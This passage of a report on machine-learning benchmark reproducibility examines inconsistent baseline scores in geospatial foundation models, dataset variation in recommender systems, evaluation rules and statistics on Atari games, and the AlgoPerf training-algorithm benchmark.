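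The lower score comes from Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Plasticity-Inspired Multimodal Foundation Model for Earth Observation*, and the higher one from Jia, Marsocci and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generative Geospatial Diffusion Models Excel as Discriminative Geospatial Foundation Models?* Both teams introduced their own models and used CROMA as a baseline. Xiong and colleagues' model, DOFA, scored 48.3 or 53.8 depending on its size, at least 18 points ahead of CROMA. In the scores that the audit took from Jia and colleagues, CROMA leads DOFA by 62.2 to 53.9. The ranking of the two models is reversed, whereas on the rebuilt ImageNet test set accuracies fell but the ranking barely changed.

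Corley and colleagues caution that this may not be a failed replication, because they could match the two results only on the conditions that the papers disclosed, and the decoders or other details may have differed. Xiong and colleagues report that they froze every encoder and trained the same type of decoder, UPerNet, for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). But in their table, an untrained encoder with random weights scored 32.4, slightly more than CROMA. Since CROMA did so much better elsewhere, it may have been given images in a form it was not built for, although the published details aren't enough to tell.

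Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 32.1-point gap. In *GeoCrossBench* (2025), CROMA's score on a related cashew dataset had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across five random seeds. If both teams' scores came from single runs with that much variation, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 7.3 points. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 5 points on a dataset this noisy.

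### A common evaluation program

m-Cashew-Plantation belongs to GEO-Bench, which, like PANGAEA, is a bundle of datasets with a recommended procedure. A bundle gives everyone the same images and labels, but each laboratory can still write its own code to load the images, adapt the model and compute the score. A harness is a program that does these steps in the same way for every model.

That code can differ in many ways for satellite images. A photograph has red, green and blue channels, but a satellite image may have a dozen, some of them infrared. Datasets store channels in different orders and units, and don't always document the units. If a model that takes red first is given blue first, it processes blue as red and gives no error message.

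Several of the audit's authors have since built a harness. In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) used it to run 100 models on six classification and 14 mapping datasets, and measured how much individual choices matter. One choice is whether to normalise the images (rescale their pixel values) with averages from the test task's dataset or from the model's pretraining data. Switching to the pretraining averages raised scores by a mean of 1.8 points, but the largest change was 37.5 points, more than the gap between the two CROMA scores. Replacing the UPerNet decoder with UNet, another common one, lowered scores by a mean of only 0.4 points. Image preparation is therefore a more plausible cause of the CROMA gap than the type of decoder, although mean changes can hide a large effect on one model.

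The choice of classifier also changed the ranking. K-nearest neighbours labels an image by a vote among the training images that the encoder represents most similarly, while a linear probe learns a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. Models scored 15.3 points higher on average with the linear probe, and about one pair of models in five changed order (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.60). SwinV2-L, a general vision model, had an average rank of 32.8 with nearest neighbours and 15.8 with the linear probe. Either classifier is reasonable, but a table that mixes scores from the two can't reliably rank the models.

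A harness doesn't guarantee correct scores. When Lehmann and colleagues asked model developers to check the code and results, the developers found faults in how the harness prepared images or extracted features for several models, which would have made those models look worse than they were. An unnoticed mistake in a shared harness would affect every paper that uses it, but anyone can inspect the code. *Earth Embeddings* (2026), a review that cites the audit, also calls for an independently maintained harness rather than more one-off benchmarks.

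### Recommender systems: one name, several datasets

Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, shows that using popular datasets isn't enough to make results comparable. *FINALLY* (Owie, 2026) cites an analysis of the 58 full papers at the field's main conference in 2024. Amazon datasets appeared in 22 of them and MovieLens, a family of film-rating datasets, in 20. But as with Iris, datasets with the same name can contain different data.

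One reason is that researchers often prune datasets by removing users or items that appear fewer than a set number of times, as Schulz (2025) explains in *Algorithm Performance Spaces for Strategic Dataset Selection*. If one team drops everyone with fewer than five ratings and another drops everyone with fewer than 20, the second team's test will often be easier, because it includes only people for whom the system has a lot of data. Datasets also change while keeping the same name. The Yelp dataset of business reviews, for example, has had at least three major versions.

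Researchers also split the data differently. With a random split, a system may learn from what people watched in June and then have to predict what they watched in May. Splitting by date prevents this. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 517 papers and found that similar descriptions of a split can refer to different experimental conditions. To make scores comparable, a benchmark must therefore specify the version, the pruning rule and the exact split, or provide the finished files.

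A paper may fully specify its dataset and still use the wrong one for its claim. Schulz describes a comparison in which the order of five recommendation algorithms on a small MovieLens dataset was reversed on Amazon's musical instruments data. Owie cites an analysis of 58 conference papers, only 8 of which explained why their datasets suited the experiment.

### Convenient datasets and real uses

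Geospatial researchers tend to test on datasets that someone has already labelled, and people label images where records and funding exist, which may not be where users need maps. Lehmann and colleagues warn that rankings may change in places with different geography or a different mix of classes. They also dropped two popular datasets, PV4GER (solar panels in Germany) and Brick Kiln, because most models scored above 95% on them, though they don't regard the underlying tasks as solved. A standard accuracy score also doesn't reflect the consequences of an error, such as a wasted trip for deforestation investigators after a false alarm.

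Their mapping results show how much the choice of task can matter. DINOv3, a general vision model trained on web images, had the best average rank over the 14 mapping datasets. OlmoEarth, a model for satellite data, came tenth. But on flood mapping from Sentinel-2 optical satellite images, OlmoEarth scored 88.8 and DINOv3 76.3. On land cover in aerial photographs, DINOv3 scored 56.3 and OlmoEarth 45.7. OlmoEarth did better on floods because it could use the extra satellite channels, while DINOv3 received only red, green and blue. An agency that maps floods with Sentinel-2 would have those channels too, so the flood result is more useful to it than the average rank.

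The main argument for bespoke tasks is that they let researchers test the particular claim of their own paper. If researchers say that a model can map crops in regions with few labels, they need to test it in such a region, even if nobody else has used the dataset they choose.

### A shared core plus each paper's own tests

Corley and colleagues propose a small shared core of benchmarks, with further tasks for particular sensors or uses, much like the Hub and Spokes design that speech researchers adopted in the 1990s. The core would have separate tracks for optical images, radar, time series and other kinds of data, and authors would report results only on the tracks they claim their model can handle. In an accompanying checklist for reviewers, Corley and colleagues ask for at least three core benchmarks per paper.

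The core tasks show how a model compares with others under the same conditions, and the bespoke tasks show whether it does what its authors built it to do. Core results can also help readers judge the bespoke ones. If a well-known baseline scores far below its usual level on the core tasks, the authors probably set it up badly, and their comparison on the bespoke tasks deserves less trust.

The audit also recommends marking every baseline score as copied or rerun. For a copied score, authors would name the source and its protocol. For a rerun, they would give their settings and point out any large difference from the published score. A copied score may come from different test conditions or repeat a mistake, such as the wrong label on the ResNet score. A rerun can match the conditions, but authors have less reason to tune a competitor's model than their own. The marks don't remove either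 problem, but readers can use them to see which one to look for. Readers could not have worked out what went wrong with CROMA's 30.1 from the word "rerun" alone, but they might have from the full settings. Authors can adopt this practice before the field agrees on a core.

Three other recommendations would make reruns easier and more informative. Authors should release the trained model's weights (39% of the papers did not), run each test at least three times if they have enough compute, and use a common evaluation harness.

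The audit's remaining recommendation is that any paper that changes both the pretraining data and the method should include at least one comparison on public data. Otherwise, a higher score doesn't show whether the new data or the new training algorithm helped. Of the 126 papers that name their pretraining data, 94 used a combination of datasets that no other paper used. Fuller notes in *Why you shouldn’t trust results tables in remote-sensing-foundation-model (RSFM) papers* that even models labelled "ViT-B" differ in architecture, as well as in training data and schedule.

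### Choosing the core and preventing tuning

Corley and colleagues suggest starting with the most popular benchmarks or the GEO-Bench and PANGAEA collections, then having model developers, benchmark maintainers and practical users choose the core together. They acknowledge that old or popular benchmarks are not automatically the right ones. Lehmann and colleagues still call the choice of datasets an open question because it changes the overall ranking. Adding more Sentinel-2 tasks to the core would help OlmoEarth, while more aerial photographs would help DINOv3.

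Most people with the expertise to choose the datasets have some stake in the outcome. Three of the audit's nine authors helped create GEO-Bench, and another, Anthony Fuller, helped create CROMA. *GEO-Bench-2*, by Fraccaro, Lacoste and colleagues, presents the successor collection as the work of IBM, ServiceNow and a working group of the AI Alliance, and IBM also builds geospatial models. These ties are a good reason to involve flood agencies, crop monitors and other users who have no model in the ranking, though they don't show that anyone has chosen datasets unfairly. Separate tracks would also make the choice of datasets matter less, since no single average would determine which model is best.

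Once a core exists, developers will have a reason to tune their methods to it. Corley and colleagues accept this objection and propose to update the core in numbered versions, allow new tasks, and add tests on regions and dates absent from the training data. New versions would limit how long developers can tune to the same tasks, but scores from different versions would be comparable only if someone reran the older models, which released weights and a common harness would make practical. Tests on new regions can expose a model that has learned the peculiarities of one place, but developers can tune to those tests too if they are public.

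The leaderboard rules in *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) let the organisers reject entries that nobody can reproduce or that show "per-dataset over-engineering". These rules may deter blatant cases, such as a separate training recipe for each dataset. They are less useful against a team that tries 200 general recipes and submits the one with the best average, because its entry looks the same as one from a team that tried a single recipe.

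Developers can still see the tasks under all of these measures, so much of the protection against overfitting has to come from bespoke tasks. A method that leads because it was tuned on the core should lose some of that lead on other tasks. This check is weak when the method's own developers choose the other tasks, since they can pick favourable ones, and much stronger when other groups test the method on their own tasks. Corley and colleagues published the audit in May 2026 and the harness followed in November, so it is too early to know whether a core would lead to overfitting or whether other groups' tests would reveal it.

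## Atari games: a shared suite run under different rules

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It usually practises in a simulator, such as a video game, and so produces its own training data.

Unlike developers of geospatial models, reinforcement-learning researchers agreed on a set of tasks early on. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE; Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gives agents the same interface to dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. The agent receives the picture on the screen, chooses one of 18 joystick actions and gets any change in the game's score as its reward. Game designers made the games for people, so researchers could not have shaped them to suit a particular method.

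Bellemare and colleagues also planned for overfitting. They tuned their methods on five games, then tested them on 50 others picked at random from 123 suitable ones. One of their methods, DISCO, which detects objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the new ones. On Zaxxon, a shooting game, it scored 70, while a method that grouped similar-looking screens scored 3,365.

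### Different rules for the same games

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reviewed how researchers were testing on the ALE, which hundreds of papers had used by then. It found that the rules varied so much that direct comparisons were often difficult or misleading. Several changes to the original rules came from the 2015 paper on DQN (Deep Q-Networks), the first method to reach human-level scores on a large share of the games. The table compares the original rules, DQN's rules and the standard Machado and colleagues proposed. An episode is one play of a game.

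| Rule | Original, 2012 | DQN, 2015 | Proposed standard, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of randomness | none | up to 30 idle moves at the start | 25% chance at each frame of repeating the last action |
| Frames per chosen action | 5 | 4 | free choice, but skipped frames count as training |
| End of a training episode | game over or 5 minutes | loss of a life | game over |
| Amount of training | 5,000 episodes | 200 million frames | 200 million frames |
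| Reported score | average of 500 episodes after training | best version seen during training, tested again | average of the last 100 training episodes, at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames |

Each of these choices can affect the scores. Training for a fixed number of episodes favours agents that learn early, because good players survive longer and get more practice per episode. Ending a training episode when the agent loses a life can teach it to avoid danger, but Machado and colleagues cite evidence that it can also lower scores. Reporting only the best version's score hides instability. On Centipede, for example, an older method called Sarsa(λ) reached a high score early and then collapsed.

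The amount of training can also change how methods rank. Machado and colleagues compared DQN with Sarsa(λ) on 60 games. After 10 million frames, DQN was ahead on fewer than 20% of them, but after 100 million the two methods performed about equally well. Two papers that train for different lengths could therefore test the same methods on the same games and disagree about which is better.

Researchers could remove these differences by rerunning older methods under their own rules, but a single run of 200 million frames on one game amounts to about 38 days of play. This is one reason they compared scores from different protocols instead, much as geospatial researchers copy baseline scores.

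### Agents that memorise a game

The original rules also had a flaw that affected almost every game. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, so the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could score well by finding a good sequence of actions and repeating it without looking at the screen. This is task overfitting, because the high score would disappear in a game that varied.

To show how well this can work, some of the same researchers had built an agent called the Brute. It records every action sequence it has tried, repeats the best one so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better sequence. In an earlier test, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Adding more games would not have exposed the trick, because nearly all of them shared the flaw.

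The remedy that Machado and colleagues propose is called sticky actions. If the agent chooses action a at frame t, the game carries out

- a, with probability 1 − ς
- the action from frame t − 1, with probability ς

where ς is 0.25. A new action therefore starts a third of a frame late on average, which hardly matters to an agent that watches the screen, since the console shows 60 frames per second. A memorised sequence, however, depends on exact timing. If it changes action 20 times, all 20 changes will take effect on time in only about 0.3% of games (0.75²⁰).

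The researchers trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

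With sticky actions, the Brute lost more than 60% of its score on every game, while DQN's scores changed by at most 11%. Sticky actions therefore penalised memorisation without making the games much harder for an ordinary agent.

Other kinds of randomness were less suitable than sticky actions. DQN's idle moves vary only the start of the game, so a method like the Brute can still do well because the rest is deterministic. In Freeway, the idle moves have no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones varies the whole game but can be unfair. In Q*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, the agent can lose a life from one wrong move. With sticky actions, it can usually cancel a move before the character reaches the edge.

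Sticky actions vary the timing but leave the levels, enemies and goals unchanged, so an agent can still learn habits that work only in that version of the game. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that added randomness does not necessarily prevent or even detect overfitting. Agents with perfect training scores could perform drastically differently when tested.

### Drawing environments from a distribution

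A broader remedy is to vary the environment. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues proposed this before the ALE appeared, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011). They pointed out that a simulator gives designers unlimited data, which lets designers learn everything about a single test environment before the official test. In the extreme case, a designer could build the best solution into an agent, which would then beat every agent that has to learn.

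They therefore suggested testing agents on many environments drawn at random from a defined family, such as a helicopter simulator in which the wind differs from trial to trial. Designers can tune the agent as much as they like, but they don't know which wind it will face, so it has to adapt.

Whiteson and colleagues varied three standard tasks by adding random disturbances, changing some of the starting positions, and rescaling or distorting the numbers the agents observed. One type of agent adjusted its memory to the range of numbers it encountered, while another used a fixed range wide enough for every environment. For each type, the researchers tried 3,024 configurations on 25 environments and ran the best one on 100 new environments. The adaptive agent clearly beat the fixed one and roughly matched a third agent that knew the correct range in advance. In a single environment, the designer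 could have looked up the range, and adaptation would have brought no advantage. The researchers chose variations that would favour the adaptive agent, so the experiment shows that this kind of test can detect adaptability, but not how useful adaptability is in practice.

The proposal has an open version and a secret one. If organisers publish the family of environments, researchers can test against it for years and compare their results, but they may tune their methods to that family. Keeping the family secret protects better against this, but someone trustworthy has to run the tests. Whiteson and colleagues thought the secret version was feasible for a competition, where everyone enters at about the same time, but probably not for comparisons over many years.

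### Too few runs on Atari 100k

Even with identical rules, an agent's score depends on luck because training involves random choices. Averaging many runs reduces this effect but takes a lot of computation. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), five full runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

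The Atari 100k benchmark is a shorter version for testing how quickly agents learn. It has 26 games and allows 100,000 actions on each, a little under two hours of play. Most papers still reported only three or five runs, and a few used 10 or 20. Papers usually rescaled each game's score so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1, then reported the median over the games.

Agarwal and colleagues trained five published methods 100 times on every game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see what a typical paper might have reported. The medians varied so much that a reliable comparison would have needed about 50 to 100 runs. With five runs, for example, the data were compatible with the method SPR being anywhere from 0.09 worse to 0.18 better than the method DrQ.

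Some published conclusions changed. In the original papers, a method called OTR scored higher than DER, a version of the older method Rainbow retuned for short training, but the 100 runs suggested that DER may be better.

DER had also appeared worse than a method called CURL, this time because the two were scored differently. The CURL paper reported the highest of ten evaluations during training, whereas DER's score came from the end of training. Taking the highest result inflates the score through luck, as does picking the best of many equally good methods. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, it far exceeded CURL's published result. Much of the apparent gain of another method, SUNRISE, came from choosing the best of eight hyperparameter settings separately for each game.

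The comparison with CURL was between two different quantities, so more runs would not have corrected it. To account for chance variation between runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval. A program resamples each game's runs with replacement, recalculates the overall score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval.

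They also recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of runs and averages the rest. The median stays the same even if an agent scores zero on nearly half the games, while one very high score can inflate the ordinary mean. Two methods scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond, and a score of 50 on one of 55 games adds about 0.9 to the mean.

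The problem also arose with longer training. At 200 million frames, the M-IQN method had a higher reported median score than Rainbow, but their confidence intervals overlapped considerably. Two methods can still differ in performance when their intervals overlap, so Agarwal and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the difference between them.

### Hidden defaults

Researchers can use different rules without knowing it, because most of them use the ALE through software libraries that have their own default settings. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of PPO, a widely used algorithm, on 56 Atari games, with the same hyperparameters and five runs per game for each version. Three versions beat the human score in half of their runs, and the other two did so in less than 15%.

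The three better versions still differed significantly on nine games. With 56 games and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three such differences. Hundal and colleagues traced three of the nine to a difference in the maximum game length. Two versions stopped every game after 108,000 frames, while the original let games run longer. On Atlantis, the original averaged 2,088,141 points without that limit and 848,218 with it, close to the other two versions' 881,192 and 946,388.

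*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) argues that such choices are part of the task and that papers should specify them exactly. Researchers usually describe their algorithms mathematically, in terms of states, actions, rewards and the rules that determine the next state, but the ALE does not fix what these terms refer to. A single screen does not show which way a ball is moving, so most agents receive several recent screens at once. The number of screens changes the information available to the agent and, in Castro's experiments with DQN, had a large effect on its scores.

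Whether the episode ended when the agent lost a life also had a large effect. Two popular libraries, CleanRL and Stable Baselines3, end it then by default, while Gymnasium and Dopamine continue until the game is over. Readers therefore can't tell which rule a paper used if it mentions only "default settings".

Castro wants papers to state these settings, the length of training, and which games the researchers used for tuning and which for testing. Ideally no game would be in both groups, as in the original plan for the ALE, but Castro reports that keeping them separate has become less common. Castro also recommends paying less attention to overall scores and more to individual games, to learn why a method works. On this view, the ALE remains useful even though high scores no longer impress anyone, because researchers know it well and can modify it.

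The advice about individual games is hard to follow because training takes so much computation. Agarwal and colleagues, including Castro, had found that a reliable interval for a single game takes at least 20 to 30 runs, compared with five to ten for an overall score. Castro's own experiments use five. A researcher limited to five runs can treat a pattern in individual games as an idea to test, but not as an established result.

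### A record of deliberate variations

Researchers often have good reasons to depart from a standard. They can keep their results comparable by recording, for each departure, the standard setting, the change, the reason for it and a result under the standard setting. The example below uses real scores from Machado and colleagues for DQN and from Hundal and colleagues for PPO, but the reasons are illustrative.

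| Standard setting | Departure | Reason | Test | Standard result | Result with departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions at 25% | no sticky actions | to compare with older papers | DQN on Asterix, 50 million frames | 3,123 | 3,501 |
| 200 million training frames | 50 million | to save compute | DQN on Asterix, sticky actions | 2,867 | 3,123 |
| Limit of 108,000 frames per episode | higher limit | to match the original code | PPO on Atlantis | 848,218 | 2,088,141 |

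The last row shows that a score of two million on Atlantis is due more to the time limit than to the algorithm. The middle row shows why a record should also give the number of runs and their spread. DQN scored lower with more training, but the difference may be chance because its five scores at 200 million frames had a standard deviation of 1,355.

Each row should change only one setting, as in the Spokes that speech researchers used in the 1990s. If a paper makes several changes, it also needs a run with all the standard settings, because the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. The paper should run the same tests on at least one baseline, because a change that helps only the new method can give it a lead, while one that raises every method's score equally doesn't affect the ranking.

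These extra runs cost money, but researchers don't have to do them on every game. Castro points to Atari-5, a set of five games that other researchers selected statistically to predict results on the full suite. Researchers could use a small set like this to estimate each change's effect, though they might miss an effect that appears in only a few games.

Some papers already keep much of such a record. *AtariBench* (2026), which tests models that process both images and text, replaces the usual end of the game with a fixed 30 seconds of play, because a model's score could depend heavily on how cautious its instructions made it, and a cautious model may also play for longer. The paper tests Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash under both rules, and its results varied much more between runs under the old one. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) lists its own departures and explains whether each should raise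 or lower the scores. For example, it uses all 18 joystick actions, while most papers with sticky actions offer only the ones that matter in each game, and this smaller set should make learning easier.

### Atari research in 2026

Some recent papers use better statistics. *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports the full set of measures that Agarwal and colleagues recommended for Atari 100k. *MHWA* (2026) gives a confidence interval and the score of every run, but has only three runs on each of 14 games. On Atlantis, those runs scored 673,156, 1,078,588 and 3,320,456. The interval for its overall score runs from 0.74 to 1.03, which is too wide to show whether the method reaches the human level of 1.

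Confidence intervals for the average also don't show how much individual runs vary, which may matter to users. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these intervals shrink as researchers add runs, even if individual runs remain just as unreliable. In one of their robot-control tests, about 30% of PPO's 100 runs failed, but a range of one standard deviation around the average did not include the failures. They recommend reporting the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs.

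Training rules also differ. *ANO* (2026) ends training episodes when the agent loses a life, nine years after Machado and colleagues advised against it. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) uses sticky actions on 57 games but trains for only ten million steps. One version of its method beats PPO on 34 games in performance at the end of training, but on only 27 in average performance over all of training. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), switching between these two measures reverses the ranking of two older methods, IQN and Rainbow. That paper uses ten games, and the choice of games can also change a ranking, as it did when Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets. This is an example of what critics call the benchmark lottery.

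Researchers can also choose a weak baseline if they rely on results from a different training length. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, finds that many Atari 100k papers compared their methods with descendants of the leading methods at 200 million frames. Those methods are not necessarily the best after short training, so a new method may have beaten a weak baseline. Korkmaz also proves, for a simplified kind of learner, that a smaller model can perform better with little data and a larger one with plenty. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but it doesn't support Korkmaz's broader statement that results from long training carry no relevant information about short training.

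Sticky actions have not stopped agents from depending on details of a game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents trained on 17 original games on modified versions of those games. The tests include sticky actions, and the agents still coped poorly with the changes. This is evidence about the trained agents but not necessarily about the methods, since a good method can produce an agent that plays well only on the game it was trained on. To test whether a method is too closely tuned to Atari, researchers would have to train new agents on the modified games without changing the hyperparameters. *JAXtari* (2026), a set of fast reimplementations of ALE games with editable rules, should make that experiment easier.

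## AlgoPerf: training algorithms tested on fixed and hidden tasks

Claims of faster training have some of the same weaknesses as Atari scores, because researchers choose the training length, tuning and baseline themselves. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, sets all three. As an unusual precaution against overfitting to the tasks, its organisers also published altered versions of them and, after entrants had submitted their code, randomly chose which ones would count.

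A training algorithm, or optimizer, sets a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It takes a batch of examples, measures the network's error (the loss), and works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient). It then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. In the simplest version, with gradient g and learning rate η, the new weights are

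w − ηg.

The popular Adam family, which includes AdamW and NAdamW, gives each weight its own step size based on the size of its recent gradients. Newer methods such as Shampoo and Muon treat the weights of a layer as a matrix and adjust them jointly. This takes more computation per step, so these methods save time only if they need far fewer steps.

### Why speed claims were hard to compare

Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, cite a list of well over a hundred training algorithms. Their inventors claimed significant benefits for each, but most practitioners use none of them. An algorithm's inventors usually supply the main evidence for it, and they also decide how well to tune the baseline.

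Researchers had not agreed on when training is finished. Dahl and colleagues show two runs of the same network on ImageNet that ended with errors of 24.0% and 24.4%. The lead changed several times during training, so which run seems faster depends on when they are compared. In another test, they trained a network with AdamW for 233,333 steps and for 186,666, and the median errors were 22.6% and 22.7%. If a paper reports the longer run because its authors only wanted a low error, a new algorithm that matches that error in 20% fewer steps may seem faster, even though AdamW could have done the same.

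Small changes to the network can also reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-10, an older method called Nesterov momentum had an error of 3.8%, and AdamW had 4.1%. When Dahl and colleagues changed how far the filters move across the image in the network's last block, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's was 4.2%. Nesterov's error fell back to 3.8% when they raised its learning rate gradually at the start of training.

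The range of hyperparameters searched also affects the results. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW with 20 random trials from a narrow range of settings and 20 from a broad range that contained the narrow one. The narrow range gave better results on all eight of their tasks, lowering the error on one ImageNet task from 23.6% to 22.0%. An author could therefore unintentionally weaken a baseline by searching too wide a range with too few trials.

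### How AlgoPerf works

Dahl and colleagues built AlgoPerf in a working group of MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs computing benchmarks. The original version has eight public tasks. Two are image classification on ImageNet and two are speech recognition, with a different network for each task in a pair. The other four are predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting the properties of molecules, and translating German into English.

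Each task fixes the data, the network and a target score on validation data. The benchmark measures how long an algorithm takes to reach the target on a standard machine, which originally had eight Nvidia V100 GPUs. To set the targets, the organisers tried 200 hyperparameter settings for each of four common algorithms. They then reran the best combination of algorithm and settings 20 times and used the median result as the target.

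Entrants write only the code that updates the weights, sets up the algorithm, selects training examples and chooses the batch size. They can't alter the network, so they can't present a better network as a better algorithm. The batch size is the only thing they may deliberately vary from task to task. The rules forbid an algorithm that recognises a task from the shape of its network and looks up the best settings for it. A jury decides doubtful cases.

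There are two separate contests with different tuning rules:

- **External tuning.** The entrant supplies one range or list of hyperparameter settings for all tasks. The organisers try a fixed number of settings on each task and count the fastest.
- **Self-tuning.** The algorithm gets a single run, and any tuning it does counts towards its time. In the first competition, it had three times as long to reach the target.

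In both, the organisers repeated the whole procedure five times and used the median. The baseline followed the same rules as everyone else.

The original plan for external tuning allowed 20 settings per task. Dahl and colleagues worried that this was too many for eight tasks, since an entrant could include the best setting for each and have 12 left over. The organisers reduced the number to five for the first competition, mainly to save computation. This also prevented entrants from including a separate setting for every task.

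To combine the tasks into one score, the organisers divide each submission's time on a task by the fastest submission's time. If ρ(τ) is the share of tasks on which this ratio is at most τ, the score is

B = ⅓ ∫₁⁴ ρ(τ) dτ.

A task with ratio r counts towards ρ from τ = r up to 4, so it adds an area proportional to 4 − r. The score is therefore the average of (4 − r)/3 over all tasks. The fastest submission on a task gets 1 point, one that takes twice as long gets 0.67, and one that takes more than four times as long or misses the target scores zero.

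### Variants drawn after the deadline

Dahl and colleagues designed three variants of each task, 24 in total. Some use a different activation function (the formula that turns a unit's input into its output), while others change the starting weights, the normalisation or the number of layers. Entrants know all the candidates in advance, but the organisers draw the ones that count at random after all submissions are final.

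A submission earns no points for doing well on a variant, but if it fails there, it loses its points on the original task, as if it had never reached that task's target. It fails if it does not reach the variant's target within the time limit or takes more than four times as long as the fastest submission. An algorithm whose settings suit only the original network therefore risks scoring nothing on the original task.

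Good variants were hard to make because they had to be realistic and trainable in the original time, but different enough that the old settings no longer suited them. To test a candidate, Dahl and colleagues ran the same 200 NAdamW settings on it and on the original task, and checked whether the best settings for one ranked lower on the other. For many candidates, the best settings stayed the same. For two of the networks, they found no variants that substantially changed the rank of the best settings, so they accepted ones where a simple search found a different best learning rate.

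### The first competition

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports the results of the first AlgoPerf competition, which drew 18 submissions from ten teams. A team from Meta won the external-tuning contest with Distributed Shampoo, which trained networks about 28% faster on average than the NAdamW baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning contest and was the only submission to beat that contest's baseline, by about 8%. Most optimizers lower the learning rate on a schedule that depends on the planned length of training, but Schedule-Free AdamW averages the weights over time instead.

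The average speed-ups are rough because the calculation treats a missed target as if the algorithm had reached it just after the time limit, and it ignores the variants. CASPR Adaptive, an algorithm that earned points on only four of the eight tasks, came third by average speed-up but eighth by the official score.

The table shows the scoring for the top two submissions in external tuning. Times are shares of the time limit, and the points follow from the formula above.

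| Task | Fastest valid time | Distributed Shampoo: time | Points | Schedule-Free AdamW: time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| MRI scans | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.97 | missed | 0 | missed | 0 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Speech, Conformer | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
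| Speech, DeepSpeech | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Molecules | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0 (failed the variant) |
| Translation | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| **Score** | | | **0.78** | | **0.71** |

Shampoo was fastest on only two tasks but close to the fastest on most of the others. No submission reached all eight targets.

### What the variants changed

Schedule-Free AdamW reached the variant's target on molecules but lost its points there because it took more than four times as long as CASPR Adaptive, which the rules don't allow. It needed 61% of the time limit, and CASPR Adaptive needed 12%. Four other submissions, including the baseline, lost their molecule results for the same reason.

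Across both contests, the variants cancelled nine results on the original tasks. In eight, the submission trained the variant successfully but too slowly compared with the fastest submission. In the ninth, CASPR Adaptive stopped with an error on the translation variant. The penalties therefore depended heavily on the speed of the fastest competitor and rarely resulted from an algorithm breaking down when the network changed.

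When Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025) rescored the competition without the variants, only the submissions in seventh and eighth place swapped. But the top two, Shampoo and Schedule-Free AdamW, would have been almost level, because restoring Schedule-Free AdamW's molecule result would have earned it 0.53 points on that task and raised its overall score to about 0.77.

These figures don't show whether the variants deterred overfitting. Entrants knew about the variants and may have built more robust algorithms because of them, in which case one would expect few failures. To measure the deterrent effect, the organisers would have to run a contest without variants and then test the submissions on some by surprise.

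The organisers concluded that the variants were probably not worth the computing time and effort they required. Scoring the competition took about 49,000 hours on the eight-GPU machines, or more than five years on a single machine, and six of the 14 tasks that each submission ran were variants. The variants also took a lot of effort to design. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest replacing them with one or two more public tasks, which would make the benchmark broader and reduce the computing time it needs. However, entrants can tune to public tasks. They could already tune to the validation data, because the competition had dropped the separate test sets in the original plan. Judging by the evidence from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, reusing the same data is probably a smaller danger than tuning to a small set of tasks.

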